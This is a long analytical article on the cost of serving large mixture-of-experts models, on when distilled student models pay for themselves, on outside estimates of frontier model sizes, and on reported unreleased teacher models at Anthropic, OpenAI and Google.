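The arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters. GPUs multiply each active parameter by a number and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Behemoth therefore needs about 576 billion operations per token and Maverick about 34 billion, a 17-fold difference.

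Memory use depends on total parameters, because every expert must be loaded in case the next token needs it. At one byte per weight, Behemoth's nearly two trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. Maverick's 400 billion parameters fill five. A real service needs more GPUs than this, because the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation, which grow with the conversation's length.

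GPUs must read the model's weights from memory every time they produce a token, which takes as long for one user as for hundreds. Operators therefore process many requests together in a batch. A larger batch spreads the reading time over more users and lowers the cost per token, but each user waits longer for the next token because the GPUs do more arithmetic at each step.

This rough calculation assumes that each GPU costs $3 an hour, reads 3 trillion bytes a second, which is close to the speed of an Nvidia H100, and performs 390 trillion operations a second, as Meta's did while training Behemoth. It also assumes that the GPU reads all its weights at each step before doing the arithmetic. Reading its 80 gigabytes of memory then takes 27 milliseconds. The calculation leaves out communication between GPUs and the memory needed for each conversation, so real costs are higher.

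| Users in the batch | Behemoth on 25 GPUs: tokens per second for each user | Behemoth: cost per million tokens | Maverick on 5 GPUs: tokens per second for each user | Maverick: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | $6.79 | 35 | $1.18 |
| 500 | 18 | $2.34 | 28 | $0.29 |
| 2,000 | 7 | $1.51 | 16 | $0.13 |

With 100 users, Behemoth costs about six times as much per token as Maverick. This is close to the five-fold difference in memory because the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights. With 2,000 users, it costs about 12 times as much, and the ratio approaches 17 as batches grow and arithmetic takes up most of the time. The extra cost of serving a larger mixture-of-experts model therefore depends on how busy the service is, and it falls roughly between the ratio of the models' total parameters and the ratio of their active parameters.

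Speed is a separate problem for large models. On 25 GPUs, Behemoth can write at most about 37 tokens a second for a user, because the GPUs have to read the weights for each token. Spreading the weights over more GPUs raises this limit, since each GPU has less to read. To reach 100 tokens a second, Behemoth would need at least 67 GPUs and Maverick at least 14, and the GPUs would spend more time passing results to one another.

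Input costs less to process than output. GPUs can process all the tokens in a prompt together because the whole prompt is available at the start, but they must generate an answer one token at a time. This is why API prices are usually higher for output. GPT-4.5's output price was only twice its input price, compared with four times for GPT-4o, which is another sign that OpenAI's prices were not a simple multiple of its costs.

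### When a student pays for itself

A developer that has finished a large model can serve it directly or pay once to train a student and serve that instead. The student becomes the cheaper choice after this number of tokens:

break-even tokens = C / (t − s)

C is the extra cost of training the student, t is the teacher's serving cost per token, and s is the student's. The teacher's training cost does not appear because the developer has already paid it in both cases.

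Meta reported 2.38 million GPU-hours for Maverick's pretraining, which cost about $7.1 million at $3 an hour. With 500 users in a batch, Maverick costs $2.05 less per million tokens to serve than Behemoth, so the savings cover its pretraining cost after about 3.5 trillion tokens. That would take just under a year if 10 million people each generated 1,000 tokens a day, or five weeks with 100 million people. The break-even point doesn't depend on the price of a GPU-hour, since that price changes the training cost and the savings in the same proportion.

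The result depends much more on how the student learns. If Meta had run a finished Behemoth over all of Maverick's training text, the extra computation would have raised the break-even point to about 23 trillion tokens. Codistillation avoided most of that computation. Training the student on a much smaller amount of teacher-generated text also avoids most of it.

The formula also assumes that the two models are equally useful. If customers will pay a premium p per token for the teacher's better answers, the denominator becomes t − s − p. Once the premium covers the difference in serving cost, a student never pays for itself. The GPT-4.5 customer who called the model underpriced was describing such a case. A developer with some customers who will pay the premium and others who won't has reason to sell both models, if it has enough GPUs. A developer with few users may do best to serve only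 the teacher, which suggests that distillation mainly suits companies with a mass market.

### Why reinforcement learning favours smaller models

Developers also run their models heavily before release. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates these attempts token by token, as it does answers to customers, so they cost as much to produce, but the developer earns nothing from them.

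Suppose a developer has 1,000 GPUs, and each round of training needs 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Under the assumptions above, Behemoth takes 29 minutes to generate one round of attempts and Maverick takes six. Each round uses the weights updated after the previous one, so the rounds have to run in sequence. A thousand rounds would take Behemoth about 20 days and Maverick about four, not counting the time to update the weights. Every experiment with a new scoring rule or set of problems takes correspondingly more GPU time on the larger model.

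In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI uses this cost to help explain why OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 as a result. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance by doing more post-training.

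Epoch illustrates this with a GPT-4.5 that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would achieve similar overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining. These figures are illustrative, but they show how weak the case for serving GPT-4.5 had become. If the replacement saved $66 per million tokens, the gap between OpenAI's two average prices, its $22 million cost would be recovered after about 330 billion tokens, a tenth of the figure for Maverick. Prices include a profit margin of unknown size, so the true saving is smaller, but even if it were half as large, the break-even point would be only about 670 billion tokens.

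OpenAI could have post-trained GPT-4.5 itself. At launch, it described such models as "an even stronger foundation for reasoning". Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, and that rivals, especially Anthropic in coding, were pressing it to release something soon. Epoch is less sure that the cost of serving played a part, since OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a cheaper one. Its analysis uses no internal OpenAI figures and gives no evidence that OpenAI distilled GPT-4.5 into GPT-5.

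Large models are better suited to scoring answers than to writing them. When a teacher model scores a student model's finished answer, it can process all the tokens together, as with a prompt, instead of generating them one by one. A developer can therefore have a small model write the answers and a very large one score them, and get some benefit from the larger model without waiting for it to write.

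### Epoch's 2024 estimate that models had shrunk

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's size from its price and speed. The best-known attempt, Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Epoch, 2024), appeared two months before GPT-4.5. Erdil argued that leading models had become roughly ten times smaller since GPT-4. He put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion.

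His strongest evidence came from models whose sizes were public. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. This showed that a much smaller model could reach GPT-4's level, but it didn't show that OpenAI had built one.

For closed models, Erdil compared prices and speeds. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. It served GPT-4 Turbo, the previous version, at no more than about 55 tokens a second for $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil then used an Epoch model of serving costs, which assumed Nvidia H200 GPUs at $3 an hour, to estimate how cheaply and quickly an operator could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he warned that this estimate could easily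 be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second for $15. A very efficient operator might just match that with the original GPT-4, but would make no profit. Since Anthropic presumably did make a profit, Erdil concluded that its model was smaller than GPT-4 but larger than GPT-4o.

He offered several explanations for the shrinkage, most of which concern serving cost. Demand rose sharply after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so developers had reason to train smaller models on more text than would minimise training cost alone. Meta did this with Llama 3, which had the same number of parameters as Llama 2, 70 billion, but was trained with more compute. Distillation improved small models further. Reasoning models also made speed more valuable, because a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees has to run much faster than a person reads.

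Two other explanations concern training. The first is a change in the formulas for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. The formulas that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 favoured very large models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers published a correction, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, that favoured smaller models with more text. The second is synthetic data. By having a model write the training text, a developer can spend more compute on each token, which raises training compute without making the model larger.

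The method has several weak points. OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count, so any error in the 1.8 trillion figure carries through to the estimate for GPT-4o. Profit margins are unknown. Developers also improve their serving software without changing the model. OpenAI attributed the lower prices of the GPT-4.1 series to "efficiency improvements to our inference systems". An analyst who assumed that the software had stayed the same would mistake such a price cut for a sign of a smaller model.

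The estimate also depends on the proportion of parameters that are active. Erdil's calculation scales GPT-4 down as a whole, which amounts to assuming that every model has the same proportion as GPT-4. This can lead to large errors for a model like Maverick, whose cost at large batch sizes depends mostly on its few active parameters. An outsider who estimated Maverick's total size from its price could be several times too low.

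Erdil also thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were likely distilled from larger models. His only evidence was their apparent size and quality, which his other explanations would account for just as well. The article is therefore reasonable evidence that the released models were smaller, but weak evidence that either was distilled.

He predicted that the shrinkage would not continue. He gave an 80% probability that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also calculated that an operator could already run a model of around 100 trillion parameters, but at about $3,000 per million output tokens, a price he doubted most customers would pay. GPT-4.5 fits the forecast if OpenAI meant parameters when it called the model its "largest", and Behemoth fits by a small margin. But Meta never released Behemoth, and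 OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 in its API for less than five months. In September 2025 Epoch wrote that developers were, for now, still releasing relatively small models. Nobody can score the forecast properly because the companies that matter most do not publish their parameter counts.

### Estimates from what models know

By 2026, researchers had developed methods of estimating a model's size that do not use prices. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how many obscure facts a model can recall. Each parameter can store only a limited amount of information, so the number of facts a model knows sets a minimum on its number of parameters, whatever hardware it runs on. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and Li applied it to 201 models from 27 developers. He argues that estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more because they depend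 on assumptions about GPUs, batch sizes and software.

For mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, and active parameters explained 41%. Price and speed depend heavily on the active parameters, while factual recall depends more on the total, so the two approaches complement each other. Recall also gives too low an estimate for a model trained to refuse many questions.

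The results suggest that models stopped shrinking. The commentator Alan D. Thompson reproduces Li's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion. Even the low end is well above the figure Erdil used for GPT-4. But the central figure deserves little confidence. The interval covers a ninefold range, and the estimate is an extrapolation, because Li fitted his formula to 89 open models, few if any of which can have been that large.

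*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a related signal, how accurately a model can reproduce fragments of well-known texts. The method gave reliable lower bounds when tested on open models of known size, and it ranked each company's closed models in the expected order of size. By these estimates, some developers' models grew strongly from one generation to the next while others' stayed below a ceiling, so it is no longer true across the whole industry that released models are shrinking, or that they are growing.

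GPT-4.5's results fit the idea behind both methods. It beat o3-mini by 47 points on factual questions but lost to it by 51 points on competition mathematics, so small models seem to acquire reasoning much more easily than stored knowledge. The same would apply to a distilled model, which can learn to reason like its teacher but has room for fewer of its teacher's facts. Tests of recall would therefore estimate the size of the model being tested, but they can't show whether a larger model taught it.

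## Claude 3.5 Opus and the 2024 reports of hidden teachers

Customers could use GPT-4.5 briefly and at a high price, but Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it announced in 2024. Claude 3.5 Opus became the best-known alleged case of an unreleased teacher after analysts at SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had used it to improve a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then denied that any larger model was involved in training Sonnet, but there were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it is unclear whether he meant both.

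### How the model went missing

Anthropic names its models by size, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus the largest. It released Claude 3 in all three sizes in March 2024. On 20 June it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and promised in the launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, to release 3.5 Haiku and 3.5 Opus "later this year". Willison (2024) noted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the new Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on almost all of Anthropic's internal tests at a fifth of the price. A 3.5 Opus would therefore have had to be much better than its predecessor to justify an Opus price.

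On 22 October Anthropic released an improved Sonnet under the same name and announced 3.5 Haiku, but not Opus. Users noticed that Anthropic had removed the promise of a 3.5 Opus from pages on its website. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* recounts a rumour that the October Sonnet was a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, from a failed Opus run. That is unlikely, because a checkpoint has as many parameters as the finished model and costs as much to serve, yet Anthropic charged the same $15 per million output tokens for the October Sonnet as for the June version.

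In an interview published on 11 November, Amodei said that Anthropic still intended to produce a 3.5 Opus, "as far as we know", but he would not give a date (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Asked why new models take so long, he listed months of pretraining, a post-training phase that is hard to get right, trials with early customers, safety tests by Anthropic and outside bodies, and the engineering needed to serve the model. A model that has finished pretraining can therefore still be a long way from release.

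Two days later Bloomberg published a less reassuring account, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having trouble developing 3.5 Opus. One of them said that after training, the model did better on evaluations than the older version, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and the cost of building and running it. Anthropic declined to comment on this, but said that removing the wording from its website was a marketing decision to show only models that were available and had benchmark scores.

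### The SemiAnalysis claim

On 11 December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) contradicted Bloomberg in *Scaling Laws*. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well", but that the company chose to use it internally. They said Opus generated synthetic data and helped with reward modelling, and that Anthropic used both, along with user data, to improve Sonnet. They gave no source for these claims.

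The same article describes how large developers use these techniques, which suggests how the process might have worked. To produce synthetic coding data, a strong model writes many solutions to each problem, and the developer keeps only those that pass automatic tests, a procedure called rejection sampling. The smaller model then trains on those solutions. Where no automatic test exists, a strong model can judge the outputs instead.

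Reward modelling also relies on people or a strong model to judge which of two answers is better. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then uses it to score the smaller model's answers during reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues argue that a better judge produces better training data at every step. If so, a model that is too expensive to sell could still be worth building as a judge.

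Neither technique adds parameters to the student. According to the reports, the October Sonnet therefore cost about as much to run as the June version but performed much better, so Anthropic had little reason to sell Opus. The unchanged price fits this account, but it would fit equally well if Anthropic had improved Sonnet's post-training without a larger model.

The size of the improvement isn't good evidence that Opus taught Sonnet either. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the October Sonnet scored 49%. Anthropic's much smaller 3.5 Haiku scored 40.6%, above the June Sonnet, according to the announcement that Willison (2024) quotes. So Anthropic had improved models of two sizes at about the same time. Opus could have taught both, but better data and methods would also explain the gains.

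### Whether Opus was good enough to sell

SemiAnalysis wrote that Opus had scaled "appropriately", meaning that it was as good as its size predicted, but Bloomberg's source said that it fell short. Such predictions rest on the expectation that a model trained with more compute will perform better by a predictable amount. Amodei later illustrated this with made-up figures, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Nobody has published scores that would show whether Opus performed as well as predicted.

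The following week, *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that the two accounts were largely compatible. In both, Anthropic trained the model and did not release it, and a disappointing model can still be useful as a teacher. The article also argued that Opus was probably not dramatically better than Sonnet, since Anthropic could have sold a dramatically better model at a high price. OpenAI, for example, had just started charging $200 a month for a plan that included its most powerful reasoning model.

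This is a reasonable inference, though a company short of chips may hold back even a profitable model. But Anthropic's later behaviour supports the newsletter. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 at the same price as Claude 3 Opus, so it had not concluded that models at that price were a bad business. Something about 3.5 Opus in particular, or about Anthropic's capacity in late 2024, probably kept 3.5 Opus off the market.

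Bloomberg's source compared 3.5 Opus with "the older version", presumably Claude 3 Opus, which the June Sonnet had already overtaken. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 3.5 Opus was better than either version of Sonnet. Only SemiAnalysis's account implies that it was, since Anthropic is unlikely to have used a weaker model to judge Sonnet's answers.

### Amodei's denial

Amodei denied the reports in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published on 29 January 2025. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on the training run for its V3 model, and commentators were contrasting this with the billions that American companies spent. Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's" to train. He added that, contrary to some rumours, it was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

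The second statement mattered to his argument about cost. If an expensive unreleased model had helped train Sonnet, his figure of a few tens of millions of dollars would have understated what Sonnet cost to produce. He therefore had a stake in the question, though he was in a far better position to know than SemiAnalysis.

He did not deny that 3.5 Opus existed. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that AI companies use some of their spare chips for bigger models that are still unfinished or that took "more than one try" to get right. He was describing the industry in general, but his words fit 3.5 Opus well.

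Taken literally, the denial also excludes Claude 3 Opus, which had been on sale since March 2024 and would have been an obvious model to use as a judge. This is plausible, because Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and Amodei had said on the podcast that Anthropic trains "the model against itself". But he also said that Anthropic sometimes uses preference data from old models to train new ones. If any of that data came from Claude 3 Opus, the literal reading is too strong.

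### Which Sonnet he meant

SemiAnalysis's claim was about the October Sonnet only, but the dates in Amodei's essay point to the June version. He wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before the essay, which Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, works out as roughly January to April 2024. Amodei also placed Sonnet's release 15 months after GPT-4's, which gives June 2024. Any further training for the October update would most likely have come after April. On this narrow reading, Amodei and SemiAnalysis could both be right if no larger model helped to train the June Sonnet but Opus helped to train its successor.

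There are also good reasons to read the denial broadly. Amodei was answering rumours, and the prominent published rumour concerned the October version, so a denial that left it out without saying so would have been very misleading. The words "in any way" cover synthetic data and judging as well as strict distillation. The technology site The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, understood him to be ruling out synthetic data from Opus 3.5.

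Amodei also wrote that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of DeepSeek's model in many evaluations. By then, the October version of Sonnet was on sale. A Hugging Face community article, *Anthropic CEO* (2025), objects that the model he praises for coding is this later version, so he was comparing its abilities with DeepSeek's while using the June version's age. If so, Amodei was treating the two Sonnets as one model, and he may have meant both when he denied that a larger model was involved.

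His podcast interview doesn't settle the question. Asked what explained the new Sonnet's leap in programming, he said that the gains were in the pretraining, the post-training and the evaluations. If Anthropic had pretrained the October version afresh, SemiAnalysis's explanation, which relies on further post-training, would be incomplete. But his answer covered both versions of Sonnet, so it doesn't show that Anthropic did. Willison also reports that Sonnet, when asked, gives April 2024 as its training cut-off, which he finds odd because one would expect the cut-off to fall at the start of the training period. If Willison was using the October version and its answer was right, the update probably involved little or no new pretraining text. This is only slight evidence, because models are often wrong about themselves.

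It seems somewhat more likely that Amodei's denial also covers the October Sonnet, because it makes most sense as a reply to the rumour people were repeating. But his dates leave room for doubt, which one more sentence about the October update would have removed. His statement rules out a larger teacher for the June Sonnet about as firmly as any public statement can. For the October Sonnet, a probable denial from a named insider outweighs a specific claim with no stated source, but not by enough to dismiss the claim.

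### Orion and the data from smaller models

In August 2024 The Information's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* reported that OpenAI was developing a new flagship language model, code-named Orion. A person with knowledge of the situation said OpenAI was using the "bigger version" of a reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, to generate training data for Orion. OpenAI was also distilling Strawberry into a smaller version for a chatbot. The larger Strawberry was thus an unreleased teacher for both models, though it was probably smaller than Orion.

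A small reasoning model can teach a larger one because extra computing time makes up for its size, and the developer can keep only its successful attempts. A larger model trained on those answers may learn to produce them with less computing time. The writer Gwern described one version of this in a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025). Once o1 eventually finds the right answer, a developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains. Gwern thought this was much of the point of building a model like o1.

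OpenAI released a version of Strawberry as o1-preview in September 2024. In November The Information reported that Orion had trained partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 and o1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, an OpenAI employee warned that Orion might resemble those older models in certain respects.

Orion was GPT-4.5, as Fortune (2025) reported when OpenAI released it. OpenAI partly confirmed the reports by saying it had used data from smaller models, but it did not name those models. SiliconANGLE (2025) guessed from this statement that OpenAI had used a reasoning model such as o3. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the methods as alignment techniques, which serve a different purpose from the rigorous problem-solving data that The Information's sources described. OpenAI may well have used both kinds of data, but it has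 confirmed only data that improved the model's manner and grasp of what users want.

The reports of disappointing performance held up better. Bloomberg's sources had said that in late summer 2024 Orion failed coding questions it had not trained on, partly for lack of coding data, and that it was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. At the GPT-4.5 launch, Altman said that the model "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the model had been unusually difficult to develop. He said in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* that OpenAI often stops a training run, analyses it and restarts it. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which the problem was the model's performance.

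Understanding AI also took SemiAnalysis to be hinting that Orion itself was a hidden teacher, which OpenAI was keeping private and using to write training data for smaller models and judge their answers. Orion did not stay private, because OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI finished an initial round of training in September 2024, so Orion could have taught other models for about five months before anyone outside could use it, though there is no public evidence that it did.

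### The hidden GPT-5

In January 2025, before Amodei's denial, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge published *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*. The article proposed that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it internal because the model was worth more as a teacher than as a product. The newsletter called this "pure speculation" and said it had no leaks or inside information.

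The argument begins with Claude 3.5 Opus, combining Bloomberg's account of a model too weak for its cost with SemiAnalysis's account of a model that taught Sonnet. The next step is the claim that OpenAI faced the same pressures more strongly. Its large training runs had also disappointed, and with about 300 million weekly users, any increase in the cost of an answer would be very expensive. By keeping a large model internal and releasing a smaller one distilled from it, OpenAI could cut its serving costs and avoid a disappointing public launch. Epoch's estimate that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4 seemed to fit this account.

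These pressures were real and would have given OpenAI a motive to hide a large model, but they don't show that it did. The newsletter's one example of a company hiding such a model was the contested claim about Anthropic. OpenAI could also have made GPT-4o small and good in other ways, such as training it on more text, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate.

Later releases went against the theory. According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), Altman was still describing GPT-5 in February 2025 as the next big release, with reasoning built in from the start. The same month, the company called GPT-4.5 its largest model. If OpenAI had finished a bigger GPT-5 by January, that statement would have been untrue, or true only of its released models. When GPT-5 appeared in August, Epoch estimated that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It's still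 possible that OpenAI had some other powerful model in January 2025 that it never sold as GPT-5, but that claim is much vaguer, and no particular release could refute it.

### What the evidence supports for each model

Whether each model existed, whether it taught other models, and whether it was more capable are separate questions. For Claude 3.5 Opus, existence is by far the best supported of the three. Anthropic announced the model, and Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis agreed that the company had trained it, though they disagreed about almost everything else. However, Anthropic has never confirmed that it finished training the model. In the table, "more capable" means better than the best models the same company was selling at the time.

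| Model | It existed | It taught a released model | It was more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Very likely | June Sonnet: almost certainly not. October Sonnet: possible, but Amodei probably denied it | Unknown; the one detailed comparison is with an older Opus |
| The larger Strawberry | Likely, on anonymous reports | Probably taught GPT-4.5; OpenAI confirms only that smaller models supplied data | Probably, at reasoning, before o1-preview came out |
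| Orion | Confirmed, as GPT-4.5 | No public evidence | Better at factual questions, worse than reasoning models at mathematics |
| A finished GPT-5 in January 2025 | No evidence, and later releases count against it | No evidence | No evidence |

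## Google's Gemini Pro, Flash and Gemma models

Anthropic denied that a larger model was used in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4.5 was used to train its successors. Google says openly that it uses large models to train the smaller ones it sells, but it usually doesn't name the large model and sometimes doesn't say whether customers could ever use it.

Gemini is Google's family of closed models, which customers can query but not download. From 2024 until the autumn of 2026, Pro was the large model in each generation and Flash the smaller, faster and cheaper one. Gemma is a separate family of small models whose weights anyone can download.

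### Dean's account

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote the 2015 paper on distillation with Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals. In a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, the hosts asked him how Google divides its effort between the most capable models and cheap ones for its billions of users. He said Google needs both, because "you have to have the frontier model in order to then distill it" into a smaller one.

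Dean recalled that distillation began as a way to make an impractical system usable. His team had 300 million images and got much better results by training about 50 models, each a specialist in categories such as mammals or indoor scenes. Running all 50 to label one picture took too much computation, so the team trained a single model to imitate them. Today, he said, the model being imitated is often one much larger model instead of a group of 50.

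Vinyals, now a co-lead of Gemini, gave a similar account in May 2026, at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he says that Google now uses one excellent teacher and one student, and otherwise follows the original method with modest changes. The transcript attributes the same joke to different speakers in different places, so it is less reliable about who spoke than about what was said.

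Dean also pointed out that soft targets let a small model keep improving over many passes through the same data. With ordinary training text, every pass repeats the same single answer at each position, and the model eventually starts to memorise the text.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing those probabilities takes 200 kilobytes for each token of text, or 200 petabytes for a trillion tokens. A developer therefore has good reason to run the teacher alongside the student and discard the probabilities after use, or to store only the highest ones. In either case, the teacher must be good enough to learn from by the time the student trains, but the developer doesn't have to offer it for sale.

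Dean's "have to" is too strong if taken literally, because many developers now distil from teachers the same size as the student, and OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 with data from smaller models. His remark is better evidence of how Google makes Flash than of a general rule.

Both men also said that each new Flash tends to match or beat the previous generation's Pro. This doesn't show which model taught the new Flash. It might have been an internal model, the new Pro (before or after its release), or the old Pro, which Flash could have overtaken through better data and further training.

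### Pairs in which Google named the teacher

Google's clearest teacher-student pair is Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, from 2024. According to its Gemini 1.5 technical report, the company distilled Flash "online" from the much larger Pro. "Online" normally means that the teacher computes its targets while the student trains, as Behemoth did for Maverick, although Google does not state in the report whether 1.5 Pro was still in training. Google sold both models, so customers could compare teacher and student, which they could never do with Behemoth and Maverick.

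Google's wording is vaguer for the Gemini 3 generation. EU rules require developers to summarise their training data, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family states that each later model in the family "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". It refers readers to the model cards for details. On its own, the phrase could mean distillation, further training of the same weights or a shared design.

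Google uses almost the same sentence about its open models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4 states that each later model in that family "is based on Gemma 4". But Gemma 4 is the name of the whole family, which ranges from E2B to 31B, so the sentence looks like standard wording for the form and shouldn't be read as an admission of distillation in either document.

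### Gemma's teachers

Google publishes Gemma's weights but not those of the models Gemma was distilled from, whereas DeepSeek published both R1 and the small models it trained on R1's answers.

Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 describes training the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions on the probabilities produced by a larger, unnamed model, and the 27-billion version without distillation. According to a passage quoted by Hugging Face, Gemma 3's post-training used a "large IT [instruction-tuned] teacher". The passage doesn't name the teacher or make clear whether it was commercially available.

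Gemma 3's teacher was probably a Gemini model. Swift and Psounis write that Google also used distillation during Gemma 3's pretraining, and that developers have distilled models of up to 27 billion parameters, the size of the largest Gemma 3. If Google did distil that model, the teacher presumably came from outside the Gemma family, which had nothing larger. Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, which would let a student match a Gemini model's probabilities directly. This evidence doesn't show whether the teacher was available to customers or kept internal.

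Google disclosed more about Gemma 4, because the EU form has separate questions about models that are on the market and models that are not. To the first, Google answers that it used the "externally available Gemini 3 family" to generate synthetic data. To the second, it answers that it "may use fine-tuned versions of internal models" for the same purpose. This neither confirms nor rules out an unreleased teacher, and a fine-tuned internal model could be a slightly adapted copy of a public Gemini rather than a larger model.

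The form covers only synthetic data, and a model that only supplied probabilities for existing text might not count as a source of it. Google could therefore have answered accurately without mentioning a teacher like Gemma 3's.

| Small model | Teacher, as Google describes it | Did Google sell the teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes |
| Later Gemini 3 models | "Based on" Gemini 3 Pro, which may not mean distillation | Yes |
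| Gemini 3.5 Flash | One "excellent teacher", unnamed in the launch interview | Unknown |
| Gemma 2, two smaller sizes | A larger model, unnamed | Unknown |
| Gemma 3 | "A large IT teacher" | Unknown |
| Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 models, for synthetic data | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Possibly internal models, for synthetic data | No |

### What became of Ultra

Google announced the first Gemini generation in December 2023 in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro, and Ultra, the largest. It opened Ultra to paying subscribers in February 2024. A week later it announced 1.5 Pro, which it said matched Ultra's quality with less compute, so Google had little reason to keep selling Ultra.

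The next generations of Gemini have no Ultra model. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists two sizes of Gemini 2.5 and two earlier 2.0 models, and describes 2.5 Pro as "our most capable model yet". Google now uses the name for a subscription, Google AI Ultra, which costs at least $100 a month.

Some outsiders suspect that Google went on building Ultra models and kept them as teachers. The Latent Space host asked Dean whether Google was "just sitting on Ultra and distilling from that". Dean said that Google has many kinds of models, including internal ones "not necessarily meant to be released or served". He added that Google can also distil from its Pro-scale model into Flash.

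Dean's answer confirms that Google has models it doesn't intend to release. The words "as well" suggest that some of them also teach Flash, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic has admitted. But Dean was asked about Ultra and neither confirmed nor denied it, and he did not say that any unreleased model was larger than Pro or had taught a particular Flash. An internal model could equally be a specialist in one subject, a model that only grades answers, or an experiment.

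Two other statements are slight evidence against a giant Ultra. In June 2025, Google called 2.5 Pro its most capable model, which would have been true only of released models if it already had a finished and better Ultra. In the May 2026 interview, according to The Transcript Desk, Koray Kavukcuoglu, another Gemini leader, said that current models aren't much bigger than those of three or four years earlier, though he too may have meant only released models. Dean's account makes it likely that some versions of Flash had an unreleased teacher, but the claim that it was an Ultra is speculation.

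### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said there that 3.5 Pro would follow in June, but Google did not release it that month.

Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* summarises a Bloomberg report on why the model was delayed. According to the report, the model was weak at coding. Google added more programming examples to its training data in late June, but the model improved less than the company had hoped, and Google was restarting the training process. Google mentioned no problem in its own statement and said it was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash and other models with partners.

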